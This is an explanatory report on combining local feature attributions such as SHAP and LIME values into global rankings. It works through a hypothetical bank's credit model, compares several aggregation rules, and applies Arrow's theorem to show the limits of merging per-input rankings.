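# Combining Many Local Explanations into One Global Account of a Model

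## What is a local explanation, and what does it mean to combine many of them?

Feature attribution methods explain the output of a machine-learning model. The model takes in a list of features, such as a loan applicant's income and debts, and returns a number, such as a credit score. In a small linear model, each feature's coefficient shows its role. Tree ensembles and neural networks involve too many operations to be read this way, so researchers have built methods that take a trained model and work out how much each feature contributed to its output for a single input. Each feature's contribution is a local attribution, and the list of them for one input is a local explanation.

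People who have to answer for a model usually want a general account of what it relies on. They can get one by computing local attributions for hundreds or thousands of inputs and merging them into one score per feature. The resulting account depends on the rule used to merge them. In *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019) applied several rules to explanations of two text classifiers and found that the choice of rule affected how well the scores represented the model's behaviour.

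### One loan decision

A hypothetical bank uses a model that scores loan applicants in points. The average score is 50, and the bank lends to applicants who score at least 55. One applicant scores 51, so the bank turns them down. For now, the model has only two features, income and debt. This applicant scored one point above the average, and a local explanation divides that one-point difference between income and debt.

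The division is not obvious, because the effect of income may depend on debt. Suppose the expected score is 50 when neither is known, 58 when only the applicant's income is known, 47 when only the debt is known, and 51 when both are known. Learning the income first raises the expected score by 8 points, but learning it after the debt raises it by only 4. Neither figure is a better measure of income's contribution than the other.

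The usual solution comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley asked in 1953 how to divide a joint payoff. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Each employee's share is a weighted average of the extra profit they would add to each possible group of colleagues. Several researchers treated features as the employees, and Lundberg and Lee named the resulting attributions SHAP values in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017).

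Write $D$ for the set of all $d$ features and $v(S)$ for the output one would expect knowing only the features in the subset $S$. The SHAP value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the change in the expected output when feature $i$ becomes known to someone who already knows the features in $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that, if the features arrived in random order, exactly those in $S$ would come before $i$. With two features there are two orders, each with weight one half:

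$$\phi_{\text{income}}=\tfrac12(58-50)+\tfrac12(51-47)=6$$

$$\phi_{\text{debt}}=\tfrac12(47-50)+\tfrac12(51-58)=-5$$

Income added 6 points and debt took off 5. Together they make 1, the applicant's score minus the average.

SHAP values always sum to that difference, and they have three other properties. Two features get equal credit if adding either one to the same set of known features always has the same effect (symmetry). A feature that never changes the expected output gets zero. And if a model is the sum of two smaller models, each feature's SHAP value is the sum of its SHAP values in the two (linearity). Shapley proved that no other formula has all four properties, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, sketches why. The simplest $v$ equals 1 when every feature in some set is known and 0 otherwise. Features outside the set must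 get zero, and those inside must share the 1 equally. Every other $v$ is a weighted sum of these simple ones, so linearity determines its SHAP values too.

The properties concern $v$, so they guarantee less about the model than they may seem to. Symmetry, for instance, does not mean that two features with equal coefficients get equal credit. For a linear model, under the most common way of computing $v$, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. An applicant with an exactly average income therefore gets zero for income, however large the coefficient. One local explanation can miss a feature that affects nearly every other applicant's score, which is a good reason to look at many.

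### Two ways of leaving a feature out

The score someone should expect when they know only the debt depends on what they assume about the missing income, and there are two conventions for this. Conditional removal (also "observational") fills in the missing features from people who match the applicant on the known ones, so that $v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$, where $f$ is the model, $x$ is the applicant, $X$ is a random member of the population and $S$ is the set of known features. Interventional removal (also "marginal") holds the known features fixed and draws the missing ones from the whole population, even if the combination makes no sense, so that $v(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})]$, where $\bar S$ is the set of features outside $S$. The two conventions give the same value when the features are independent of one another.

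*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) works through one of the simplest cases in which conditional and interventional removal give different attributions. In a loan version of the example, half of all applicants have a high income and an expensive postcode, and the other half have neither. The model outputs 1 for a high income and 0 otherwise, and does not use postcode. The average output is ½, so an explanation of the output of 1 for a high-income applicant has to divide the remaining ½ between the two features. Under conditional removal, knowing the postcode reveals the income, so $v(\{\text{postcode}\})=1$, and postcode gets ½(1 − ½) + ½(1 − 1) = ¼. Income gets the other ¼. Under interventional removal, knowing the postcode leaves the expected output at ½, so postcode gets zero and income gets the full ½. The conditional result does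 not strictly break the rule that unused features get zero, because postcode changes $v$ even though it never changes the model's output.

Janzing and colleagues conclude that interventional removal is the right notion, because a model's inputs cause its output and it makes sense to ask what happens when one sets them by hand. The drawback is that the method queries the model about people who do not exist, such as the high earner in a postcode where nobody earns much.

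Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that the choice between interventional and conditional SHAP values depends on the purpose, and they ran an experiment to support each. In the first, they trained a logistic regression on loans from the lending site LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, and set up to ten of them to the average, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. This nearly follows from the definition, since interventional values in a linear model identify the features that change the output most when reset, but it is the relevant test for an applicant who wants to know what to change. In the second, they took gene measurements from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and ranked the genes by average absolute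 SHAP value. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes, because the model was sparse and tended to use one gene from a correlated group, and conditional values gave some of the credit to the others.

So an overseer has to decide what "relies on postcode" means. Interventional values are the better fit if the concern is whether the model's calculation uses the postcode field. Conditional values come closer if the concern is whether postcode carries information, directly or indirectly, about who gets a loan. In practice, most people get interventional values whether or not they chose them. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional removal and then approximated it with interventional removal. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) attribute the wider use of the interventional version to the difficulty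 of sampling from conditional distributions. Two global rankings of the same model on the same applicants can therefore differ because their local values were computed differently, even before those values are merged.

### From one explanation to a table

Repeating the calculation for every applicant produces an attribution table, with one row per input, one column per feature, and a local attribution in each cell. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced the explanation method LIME, calls this table an "explanation matrix". LIME fills the cells differently, by fitting a small linear model to the large model's outputs near each input and taking the size of the coefficients. The columns can also represent a model's internal features. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), for example, computes SHAP values for features inside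 a language model.

Filling the table was for a long time the slow part, because $d$ features have $2^d$ subsets. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) found an exact algorithm for tree ensembles that runs in polynomial time. They estimated that sampling methods would have needed almost two days of processor time to produce the basic explanations for one kidney-disease dataset with 10,745 patient visits. The faster algorithm made it routine to explain every row of a dataset, so what to do with all those explanations became a practical question.

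An aggregation rule turns an attribution table into one global score per feature or one global ranking of the features. The usual choice, the mean absolute rule, averages the absolute values in each column. Van der Linden and colleagues point out that a method such as LIME computes each row without reference to the others, so it is unclear how a 6 in one row relates to a 6 in another, and any way of merging the rows relies on an assumption about how their values compare.

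A table small enough to check by hand is useful for seeing what such assumptions do. Let the bank add postcode to its model, and let its applicants fall into three groups of equal size. Within a group, everyone has the same attributions apart from their signs. In absolute values, in points of credit score, they are:

| Group | Income | Debt | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 3 |
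| C | 8 | 3 | 9 |

The refused applicant belongs to group A. The bank's new postcode term adds 1 point to their score and leaves the average score at 50. Because the term is added separately to the model, linearity and interventional removal together keep the other two attributions at +6 and −5. The applicant now scores 52, still three points short of a loan.

### Merging over inputs, over models and over methods

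The literature uses "aggregation" for three different operations. The bank's table requires the one that merges explanations over inputs. The model and the explanation method stay fixed while the applicants vary, and the result describes what this one model relies on across this population.

Merging over retrained models addresses a different problem. Training usually involves some randomness, so two runs on the same data can produce equally good models that use the features differently. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, describe a credit model with two correlated features, annual income and the ratio of debt to income. Over 20 retrainings, they write, each feature can rank first about half the time. Their remedy is to average over many models, 25 in their sample code. The code first merges over inputs within each model by the mean absolute rule, then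 merges over the models. The result describes what training on this data tends to produce, rather than the particular model the bank deploys.

Researchers merge explanations from different methods because SHAP, LIME and similar methods often give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of one prediction was below 0.5. *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo, 2025) takes the rankings that SHAP, LIME and Anchor give for a single prediction and weights each by its measured quality. It then combines them into one ranking, which is still a local explanation.

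These operations are easy to confuse because they all use averages, rank sums and majority votes, but one cannot replace another. An average over 25 models cannot show whether the deployed model relies on postcode, and agreement among three methods about one applicant is not evidence about the next applicant.

### What overseers want a global account for

One purpose of combining local explanations is to find features that the model should not use. A bank may have removed a protected characteristic from its data while another feature still acts as a proxy for it. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) mentions redlining, the practice of denying credit to whole neighbourhoods, as the classic case. If postcode is one of the model's inputs, a high global score for it is a reason to investigate. If the protected characteristic itself is no longer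 an input, interventional removal always gives it a score of zero, and an auditor has to use conditional removal to get any other score.

Overseers also compare versions of a model, and *Why Should I Trust You?* shows why accuracy alone is not enough for this. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism got 94.0% right on held-out posts, while a second version, trained on cleaned data, got 88.6%. On web pages from elsewhere, the second version did better, with 69.0% against 57.3% for the original. Explanations of the original showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from message headers and had nothing to do with religion.

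The same need arises when a model stays in use while its data change. Lundberg and colleagues simulated deploying a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take, and deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through. They couldn't detect the swap from the model's overall error, but they could clearly see when it happened once they plotted each feature's contribution to the error over time.

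Finally, a global account goes into a model's documentation, for regulators, customers or whoever inherits the system. Caraker and colleagues point to the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers to disclose any "known and foreseeable circumstances" in which a system could endanger people's health, safety or basic rights. They argue that a feature ranking that changes with the random seed is such a circumstance, and they supply wording for disclosing it. But *$\phi$-Table* (2025) observes that the common format for global SHAP results is still a ranking of features by the size of their attributions, without a statistical summary of direction, uncertainty, fidelity or stability.

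## How are local explanations usually combined, and what does each rule lose?

Averaging each column of an attribution table, signs included, is the simplest way to merge the table but is useless for SHAP values, because every column averages exactly zero over a whole population.

### Why the signed average is zero

Write $v(S;x)$ for the output one would expect for applicant $x$ knowing only the features in $S$, and let $X$ be a random applicant. With conditional removal, the proof takes three lines:

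$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[v(S;X)]&=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S]\bigr]=\mathbb{E}[f(X)]\quad\text{for every }S\\
\mathbb{E}[v(S\cup\{i\};X)-v(S;X)]&=\mathbb{E}[f(X)]-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]=0\\
\mathbb{E}[\phi_i(X)]&=0
\end{aligned}$$

The first line holds because the expected score given the debt, averaged over all debts, is the overall expected score. Learning the value of another feature therefore changes the expected score by zero on average. A SHAP value is a weighted sum of such changes, so it also averages to zero. If the features are independent, interventional removal gives the same SHAP values, and the result still holds.

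Interventional values average zero even when the features are correlated, but for a different reason. Let $X'$ be a second random applicant, independent of the first. The average of $v(S;X)$ is the expected output for a composite person who has the features in $S$ from $X$ and the rest from $X'$. Swapping the two applicants doesn't change this expected output, so $S$ and its complement have the same average. Adding $i$ to $S$ therefore changes the average by the opposite of what adding $i$ to $D\setminus(S\cup\{i\})$ does. The two steps have the same weight in the SHAP formula, so they cancel.

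Both arguments require the explained applicants and the fill-in values to come from the same population. If the bank explains only its refusals but fills in missing features from all applicants, the signed average can be positive or negative. It then describes how refused applicants differ from the rest, but it still doesn't measure how much the model relies on a feature.

### What absolute values give up

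The mean absolute rule drops the signs before averaging, so a +6 and a −6 no longer cancel. It is the default in the SHAP package, whose global bar plot shows the ten features with the highest mean absolute values unless the user asks for more. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that scientists tend to merge local attributions in this simple way even though dedicated global methods exist.

The refused applicant's attributions of +6, −5 and +1 add up to 2, which is how far the score of 52 lies above the average. Without their signs, they add up to 12, which does not correspond to anything in the model's output. Global scores built from absolute values are therefore not shares of a total that the model produced.

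This rule also loses linearity. Suppose a model is the sum of two smaller models. For half the applicants, income gets +4 from the first and −4 from the second, and for the rest the signs are reversed. Income then scores 4 in each smaller model but 0 in their sum. An overseer who reviews the parts of a system separately therefore cannot add their scores to get the score for the whole system.

Grouping columns has a similar effect. Suppose the bank splits income into salary and bonus, and for every refused applicant salary gets +3 and bonus gets −2. The mean absolute rule gives them scores of 3 and 2. If the bank first adds the two attributions and reports the sum as "income", the score is 1. Both displays use the same attributions, so whoever decides how finely to divide the features also influences which ones look important. This matters because software often turns one categorical feature,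 such as region, into dozens of columns.

Some cancellation happens even earlier, inside a single cell of the table. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) points out that a SHAP value adds a feature's own effect to its share of every interaction, and that these parts can have opposite signs. The paper's example is a model with output $x_1+x_2+2x_1x_2$. If each feature is +1 or −1 at random, the SHAP value of $x_1$ is $x_1+x_1x_2$, which is zero whenever $x_2=-1$. Yet the output on those inputs is $-x_1-1$, which still depends on $x_1$. The paper proposes taking the absolute value of each component before adding them, which raises the global score of $x_1$ from 1 to 2 in this example.

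Squaring is another way to remove signs. *CIMLA* (2023), a method for comparing gene networks, takes the square root of the average squared attribution. In a linear model with independent features scaled to unit variance, this gives the absolute value of each coefficient, which people already use to rank features in such models. Since the columns average zero, it is also the standard deviation of each column. *InstaSHAP* (2025) recommends the variance because a SHAP value, like a cosine, can be zero at one input even when the feature matters, so one has to look at the whole function.

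### Four rules applied to the bank's table

Once the signs are gone, there are still many ways to summarise a column. Applied to the bank's three groups of applicants, four simple rules give four different rankings:

| Rule | Income | Debt | Postcode | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 4 | 4.33 | income, postcode, debt |
| Median | 6 | 4 | 3 | income, debt, postcode |
| Maximum | 8 | 5 | 9 | postcode, income, debt |
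| Average share of row | 0.342 | 0.356 | 0.303 | debt, income, postcode |

The last line comes from dividing each attribution by its row's total before averaging. The totals are 12 in group A, 8 in group B and 20 in group C. Debt's shares are therefore 5/12, 4/8 and 3/20, which average 0.356.

Postcode moves scores by 9 points in group C and by 1 point in group A. An auditor worried about redlining would find it at the top of the list under the maximum and at the bottom under the median. Both rankings are correct, but the rules weigh the groups differently. The maximum captures a feature's large effect on even a few people. The median gives the typical applicant's value, so it would not change if postcode's effect in group C rose from 9 points to 90.

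The share rule gives every applicant the same total weight. Under the mean, a group C applicant has two and a half times the influence of a group B applicant because the model moves their score more. Van der Linden and colleagues suspect that an attribution's importance relative to others in its row is often more informative than its absolute size for comparing rows. For credit scores, I expect absolute size to be more informative fairly often, since a point is worth the same for every applicant and the bank applies the same cutoff to everyone.

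 Some axioms single out one rule, but an overseer has to accept the axioms first.

### How developers use the default ranking

Rules disagree on real data too, and Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) studied whether developers notice in *Summarize with Caution*. In the summer of 2020 they interviewed ten people who build models in fields such as medicine, finance and retail, nine of whom had used SHAP. The interviews covered interpretability tools in general, and participants described more than forty strategies for using them. All ten used the mean absolute ranking in some way, whether to check that a model had learned something sensible, to choose which features to study further, or to explain the model to colleagues. They were also aware of its weaknesses. One called ranking features a "somewhat arbitrary way to do things", and some pointed out that the ranking can miss a rare feature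 with a large influence.

The researchers then compared four summaries of a feature's attributions: the mean absolute value, the range (highest minus lowest), the typical range (95th percentile minus 5th), and the fraction of people for whom the feature's attribution was among the three largest. They did this for two models. One predicted whether a person in the Adult dataset, drawn from the 1994 US census, earned at least $50,000 a year. The other predicted the risk of death using NHANES, a long-running health study.

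On the Adult dataset, capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute value but second by range, because a few people had unusually large losses. Capital gain ranked third by mean absolute value, scoring 0.73 compared with 0.43 for weekly working hours. But capital gain was among the top three features for only 20% of people, compared with 34% for working hours. On NHANES, red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white count ranked highly by typical range, so the red count's large range may come from a few outliers.

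Seven of the ten developers returned for a second study. Each spent about an hour with one of the models, and the three who mostly worked with medical data got the NHANES model. All seven first saw a notebook with the mean absolute ranking and detailed plots of every feature's attributions, then a second notebook that added the other three rankings. With each notebook, they had to describe what the model had learned, explain it to a non-specialist and plan how to debug it.

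Five of the seven participants looked for disagreements between the rankings. One of them traced capital gain's high mean to outliers. Another investigated a feature that was often in the top three and found patients with an implausibly low diastolic blood pressure, below 20, which probably meant missing or mistyped values. Three participants, including two of those five, looked for agreement and trusted features that ranked highly on every list.

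The extra rankings also made people less sure of their first answers. One said the rankings had "broadened my confidence intervals on how important each feature is", and another no longer knew which ranking to trust. Okeson and colleagues had hoped for this, because the detailed plots in the first notebook contained the same information but had not prevented overconfidence. The main complaint was that comparing four rankings takes time, which people in industry often lack.

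The study is small, and its participants were all experienced. Everyone saw the default ranking first, so some of the added doubt may have come from looking at the same model twice. The study also recorded what participants thought and did, but didn't measure whether they came to understand the model more accurately. Still, the two data problems they found were real features of the datasets, and they had not found them using the default ranking alone.

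### Showing a few representative inputs

One can also avoid a global score and show people a small number of well-chosen local explanations. *Why Should I Trust You?* introduced a procedure for this called submodular pick, or SP-LIME. It starts from a budget $B$, the number of explanations a person is willing to read, and proceeds as follows:

1. Explain every input with LIME, keeping only a few features per explanation, and put the absolute coefficients $W_{ij}$ in a table.
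2. Give each feature $j$ an importance $I_j=\sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}$.
3. Define the coverage of a set of inputs as the total importance of all features that appear in at least one of their explanations.
4. Starting from an empty set, keep adding the input that raises coverage most, until there are $B$ of them.

The greedy procedure skips inputs whose explanations only repeat words the reader has already seen, because they add no coverage. Finding the best possible set of inputs is NP-hard, but this procedure always reaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best coverage.

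To test it, the researchers asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to choose between the two newsgroup classifiers, one that relied on message headers and one trained on cleaned data. Each person saw six explanations of six words each. People picked the better classifier much more often when SP-LIME chose the examples than when the examples were random. In another experiment, people marked words that the classifier should not use, and the researchers retrained it without them. After three rounds, SP-LIME's examples had led to an average of 200 deleted words, compared with 157 for random examples, and to a classifier that did better on outside web pages.

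The main loss is that coverage is all or nothing. A feature counts as covered once it appears in a single explanation, even if its attribution there is tiny or it has the opposite effect on other inputs. Every cell in the bank's table is above zero, so one applicant from any group covers all three features, and choosing someone from group C, where postcode matters most, scores no higher than choosing anyone else. The procedure needs sparse explanations, but a table of SHAP values is usually dense.

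### Common words and rare words

SP-LIME's importance score, the square root of a feature's summed absolute attributions, is also a global aggregation rule. Neither taking the square root nor dividing by the number of rows changes the order of the features, so the score ranks them exactly as the mean absolute rule does. On text, this favours words like "the", which have small attributions but occur in nearly every document.

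Van der Linden and colleagues tested two alternatives, under the name GALE (Global Aggregations of Local Explanations). The average importance divides a word's total attribution by the number of documents in which that attribution is not zero:

$$I^{\text{avg}}_j=\frac{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}{\#\{i: W_{ij}\neq 0\}}$$

Homogeneity-weighted importance multiplies a word's SP-LIME score by a weight between 0 and 1, which depends on the entropy of the word's importance across the predicted classes. The weight is close to 1 for a word that matters for only one class and close to 0 for a word that matters equally for all of them.

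Their test removes words from each document in the order of the global ranking and records how far the probability of the predicted class falls. A good ranking should produce a steep fall after the first few removals. They ran it on a network that classified the sentiment of short reviews with 85% accuracy, and on one that sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics with about 75% accuracy. On both, the SP-LIME score did only slightly better than removing words at random, and the first words removed had no more effect than random ones. Both alternatives did much better. The average was slightly ahead on sentiment. The homogeneity weighting was ahead on the 20 topics, where a plain average penalises a word that is decisive for hockey posts but irrelevant to the other posts it appears in.

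This is good evidence against using the mean absolute rule to find influential words. It is weaker evidence against the rule in general, because the test only removes a word from documents that contain it. Average importance ranks words for removal without regard to how often they occur, and a rule does not score better on the test for taking frequency into account. An overseer who wants to know how much a word contributes across all documents may want frequency to count. Average importance also has a weakness, which is that a word that occurs only once can rank first if its attribution is large, even though that attribution may be noisy.

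Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2024), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, found the same bias with Anchor, a method that measures how sensitive a classifier is to changes in each word. They built a probabilistic model of Anchor's noise to reduce the advantage of frequent words with little impact. They also cut the time to find the most influential words by a factor of up to 30, from hours to minutes.

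### Merging rules and small models

Some local explanations are small models that can make predictions, so merging them produces a model that one can test directly against the original. *GLocalX* (Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues, 2021) starts from if-then rules, such as "deny if the applicant is unemployed and at least 25". Its algorithm repeatedly merges the two sets of rules that apply to the most similar groups of people. Where two rules have the same outcome, it widens the conditions they share and drops the others. Where the outcomes conflict, it keeps the more accurate rule and trims the other to reduce the overlap. It accepts a merge only if a standard criterion balancing accuracy against complexity does not get worse, and at the end it discards the least accurate rules.

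On a random forest trained to predict whether defendants would reoffend, merging reduced 1,515 local rules to 6. The six rules agreed with the forest on 87% of held-out cases, compared with 66% for all 1,515 rules together, so pooling local explanations can be worse than merging them carefully. A small decision tree trained directly on the forest's predictions agreed with it slightly more often, on 89% of cases, but used 30 rules. The advantage of starting with local explanations was therefore a shorter list.

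The widening step can also introduce claims that no local explanation contained. If one rule predicts denial for office clerks aged 50 or over, and another predicts denial for people aged 40 or over who ask for more than 5,000, the merged rule predicts denial for everyone aged 40 or over. That includes a 45-year-old manager who wants to borrow 1,000, to whom neither original rule applied. The accuracy check limits such errors but does not rule them out.

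*EXPLAINREDUCE* (Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki, 2025) avoids this by selecting local models without changing them. It measures how well each local model predicts the original model's output on every input, not just the one it was built for. A greedy algorithm then chooses a few that together predict well on as many inputs as possible, and assigns each input to the chosen model that fits it best. For the bank, the ideal result would be one local model for each of groups A, B and C, which would keep the differences that a single score per feature averages away.

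Across twelve datasets, about five local models often matched the original model as closely as a full set of 500 did. On data with four known clusters, each following its own linear formula, the selected models came close to the true formulas. But on the Adult dataset, a single linear model fitted to all the data predicted the original model's output on new people better than even the full set of local models did. One reason may be that the method gives each new person the model assigned to the most similar person in the training data. The procedure also doesn't consider where in the data each chosen model applies, so a reader may not get a clear description of whom each formula covers.

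### Explaining the error instead of the output

The signed average fails because a model's output has no preferred direction, and increases cancel decreases. Errors are different, since smaller is always better. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, use this in a method called SAGE. They define the value of a set of features as the amount by which knowing them reduces the model's average loss:

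$$V(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(v(\varnothing;X),Y)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(v(S;X),Y)\bigr]$$

Here $Y$ is the true outcome and $\ell$ is a measure of error, such as the squared difference. A feature's SAGE value is its Shapley value in this game. The scores add up to the total reduction in loss from using all the features, so SAGE keeps the sum property.

SAGE values are averages of local explanations, even though SAGE works on the whole dataset at once. For a single applicant, Shapley values can divide the reduction in error on that applicant among the features. Since $V$ is the average of the games for individual applicants and Shapley values are linear, each SAGE value is the signed average of the corresponding local values. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) does something similar for classifiers. It explains the probability the model gives to the correct label,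 and the signed averages of its local values add up to the accuracy gained from using the features.

A small example shows how SAGE differs from the mean absolute rule. Suppose income moves a score up or down by 3 points and debt moves it up or down by 2, independently and equally often. Under the mean absolute rule they score 3 and 2, whatever happens to the loans. Under SAGE with squared error, the scores depend on the outcomes:

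| What the true outcome depends on | SAGE, income | SAGE, debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income by 3 points, debt by 2 (as in the model) | 9 | 4 |
| Income by 1.5 points, debt by 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Debt by 2 points only | −9 | 4 |

The model is the same in every row, and income moves every applicant's score by 3 points. In the middle row, income gets a SAGE value of zero because the model overstates its effect by a factor of two, and the resulting error exactly cancels the benefit of using it. So a SAGE value of zero does not mean that the model ignores a feature. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) adds that a feature the model doesn't use can get a positive value if it is correlated with one the model does use. Covert and colleagues acknowledge this, and it follows from conditional removal, but in practice their software samples the missing features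 interventionally.

To measure reliance rather than usefulness, one can replace the true outcome with the model's own output. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) studies this version, in which the scores divide up the variance of the model's output. In the example, income would get 9 and debt 4 in every row.

Covert and colleagues tested SAGE on five datasets by retraining models on several thousand subsets of the features and checking whether each subset's total score predicted the retrained model's performance. SAGE came first or close to first on every dataset, but it had only a tiny lead over permutation tests, a much simpler method that shuffles one column at a time and measures how much worse the model gets. On bank marketing data, the correlation was 0.994 for SAGE and 0.992 for permutation tests. They did not test the mean absolute rule, so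 the experiment does not show that SAGE improves on the usual practice.

The case for SAGE as a monitoring tool is stronger. In one experiment, shifting the month by one in a copy of the bank marketing data reduced the model's accuracy and sharply lowered the SAGE value for month, which pointed to the corrupted feature. SAGE also needed between a hundred and ten thousand times fewer model evaluations than computing and averaging the local values. But it requires true outcomes, and a bank never finds out whether the people it turned down for loans would have repaid.

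## Can the feature rankings of many inputs be merged into one fair ranking?

Averaging attributions makes sense only if 6 points mean the same on every input. If that is doubtful, we can discard the sizes, keep the order of the features on each input, and treat each ranking as a ballot. *What are the best systems?* (Colombo, Noiry and colleagues, 2022) does this for benchmarks of language software, with a ranking of systems for each task, because tasks use different scales and the task with the largest numbers can decide the average.

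In the bank's table, the absolute attributions give each group of applicants a different ranking:

| Group | Ranking |
|---|---|
| A | income, debt, postcode |
| B | debt, postcode, income |
| C | postcode, income, debt |

The obvious method, comparing the features two at a time and following the majority, cannot merge these rankings because the results form a majority cycle. Groups A and C rank income above debt, groups A and B rank debt above postcode, and groups B and C rank postcode above income. Whichever feature the bank names as the most important, there is another that two thirds of its applicants rank higher.

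The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern among voters in 1785. Other ways of merging the ranks can't do much better on this table. Suppose we rename income as debt, debt as postcode and postcode as income. Group A's ranking becomes group B's, B's becomes C's, and C's becomes A's, so the bank still has the same three rankings in the same proportions. A rule that uses only ranks, and treats all applicants alike and all features alike, must therefore produce a three-way tie.

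### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked which rules for merging rankings meet a few conditions that seem hard to object to. The table gives these conditions as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014). The right-hand column is this report's own application of them, with inputs as the voters and features as the candidates.

| Condition | Voters | Attributions |
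|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule handles every possible list of individual rankings, including rankings with ties | The rule handles every possible attribution table |
| Social ordering | The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle | The result is always a global ranking of the features |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone strictly prefers x to y, the group does too | If income outranks debt on every input, it outranks debt globally |
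| Non-dictatorship | There is no one whose strict preferences the group always shares | There is no input whose strict order the global ranking always follows |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's order of x and y depends only on how each person orders x and y | The global order of income and debt depends only on how each input orders income and debt |

Arrow's theorem is that no rule meets all five conditions when there are more than two alternatives and a finite number of voters. One proof uses *decisive* sets of inputs. A set is decisive for income over debt if the global ranking puts income above debt whenever the rankings of all inputs in the set do, regardless of the other inputs' rankings.

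1. The set of all inputs is decisive for every pair, by weak Pareto.
2. Suppose a set $G$ gets its way on one pair, say income over debt, when every input outside $G$ disagrees. Take a table in which the inputs in $G$ rank income, debt, postcode, and all the others rank debt above both income and postcode. Globally, income is above debt because $G$ gets its way, and debt is above postcode because everyone agrees, so income is above postcode. The inputs outside $G$ can order income and postcode however they like. By independence, $G$ is therefore decisive for income over postcode. Repeating the argument with other pairs makes $G$ decisive for all of them.
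3. Now split a decisive set into two parts, $G_1$ and $G_2$. Give $G_1$ the ranking of the bank's group A, $G_2$ that of group B, and everyone else that of group C. Both parts rank debt above postcode, so the global ranking does too. If it also puts income above postcode, then $G_1$ has got its way against all the other inputs. If it doesn't, debt is above postcode and postcode is at least level with income, so debt is above income, and $G_2$ has got its way against all the others. By step 2, one of the two parts is decisive for every pair.
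4. Repeat step 3 until the decisive set contains a single input. That input is a dictator.

The proof constructs the bank's cycle repeatedly, in ever smaller sets. Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, warns against reading such theorems as proof that no aggregation is possible. Many rules remain, but each fails some condition, and they can give different results. Arrow called his conditions value judgments, so it is reasonable to ask which of them a feature ranking needs.

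### Which conditions matter for features?

When the rankings are of features, non-dictatorship matters more for accuracy than for fairness. Inputs, unlike voters, have no interests that a dictator can override, so the condition looks like the easiest to drop. But under a rule with a dictator, one applicant would be chosen before any attributions were computed, and that applicant's ranking would be reported as the bank's even if it described nobody else.

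One applicant's ranking can happen to match the global one without doing any harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Zelig, who sits on a committee of three and always adopts the preferences of whoever is next to him. He is on the winning side of every majority vote, which makes him a dictator in Arrow's sense, although he decides nothing. Similarly, a very typical applicant's ranking could match the global one without determining it.

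Unrestricted domain makes sense as a requirement because people choose an aggregation rule before they see the table, and then use it on many models. It may seem pointless if we consider only one fixed model and explanation method, since these give each input only one ranking and the rule would never have to handle others. Susan Hurley made a similar objection about moral criteria, arguing that a criterion, unlike a voter, could not have ranked the same options differently.

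Awkward tables can't be ruled out in advance either, because even very simple models produce them. In a model that adds up one term per feature, each SHAP value under interventional removal is the feature's term minus that term's average. If no two applicants share a value of any feature, a modeller can choose terms that produce any absolute attributions, as long as the signed values in each column sum to zero.

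Relaxing the demand for a proper ranking helps little. Allan Gibbard studied rules that may place A level with B and B level with C while putting A above C. If such a rule meets Arrow's other conditions, there is a group of voters (here, inputs) that decides the result whenever its members all agree, and each member can block any strict ranking that goes against its own. A rule that treats all inputs alike must include every input in this group. Income then ranks above debt only if no input's ranking puts debt above income, and in a table with thousands of rows, few pairs of features would meet that condition.

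Weak Pareto is harder to object to, but SAGE can violate it because the feature that changes the model's score most on every input can still rank last. This is defensible because SAGE measures how useful a feature is, not how much the model relies on it.

The remaining condition is independence, under which income and debt change places in the merged ranking only when an attribution to income or debt has changed. Someone monitoring a model would want this, because otherwise a change to the postcode term could look like a change in how the model uses debt. In elections, independence also limits strategic voting, and the political scientist Iain McLean has argued for it on that ground. Manipulation could also affect feature rankings, because the developers who choose the table's columns may want a particular result.

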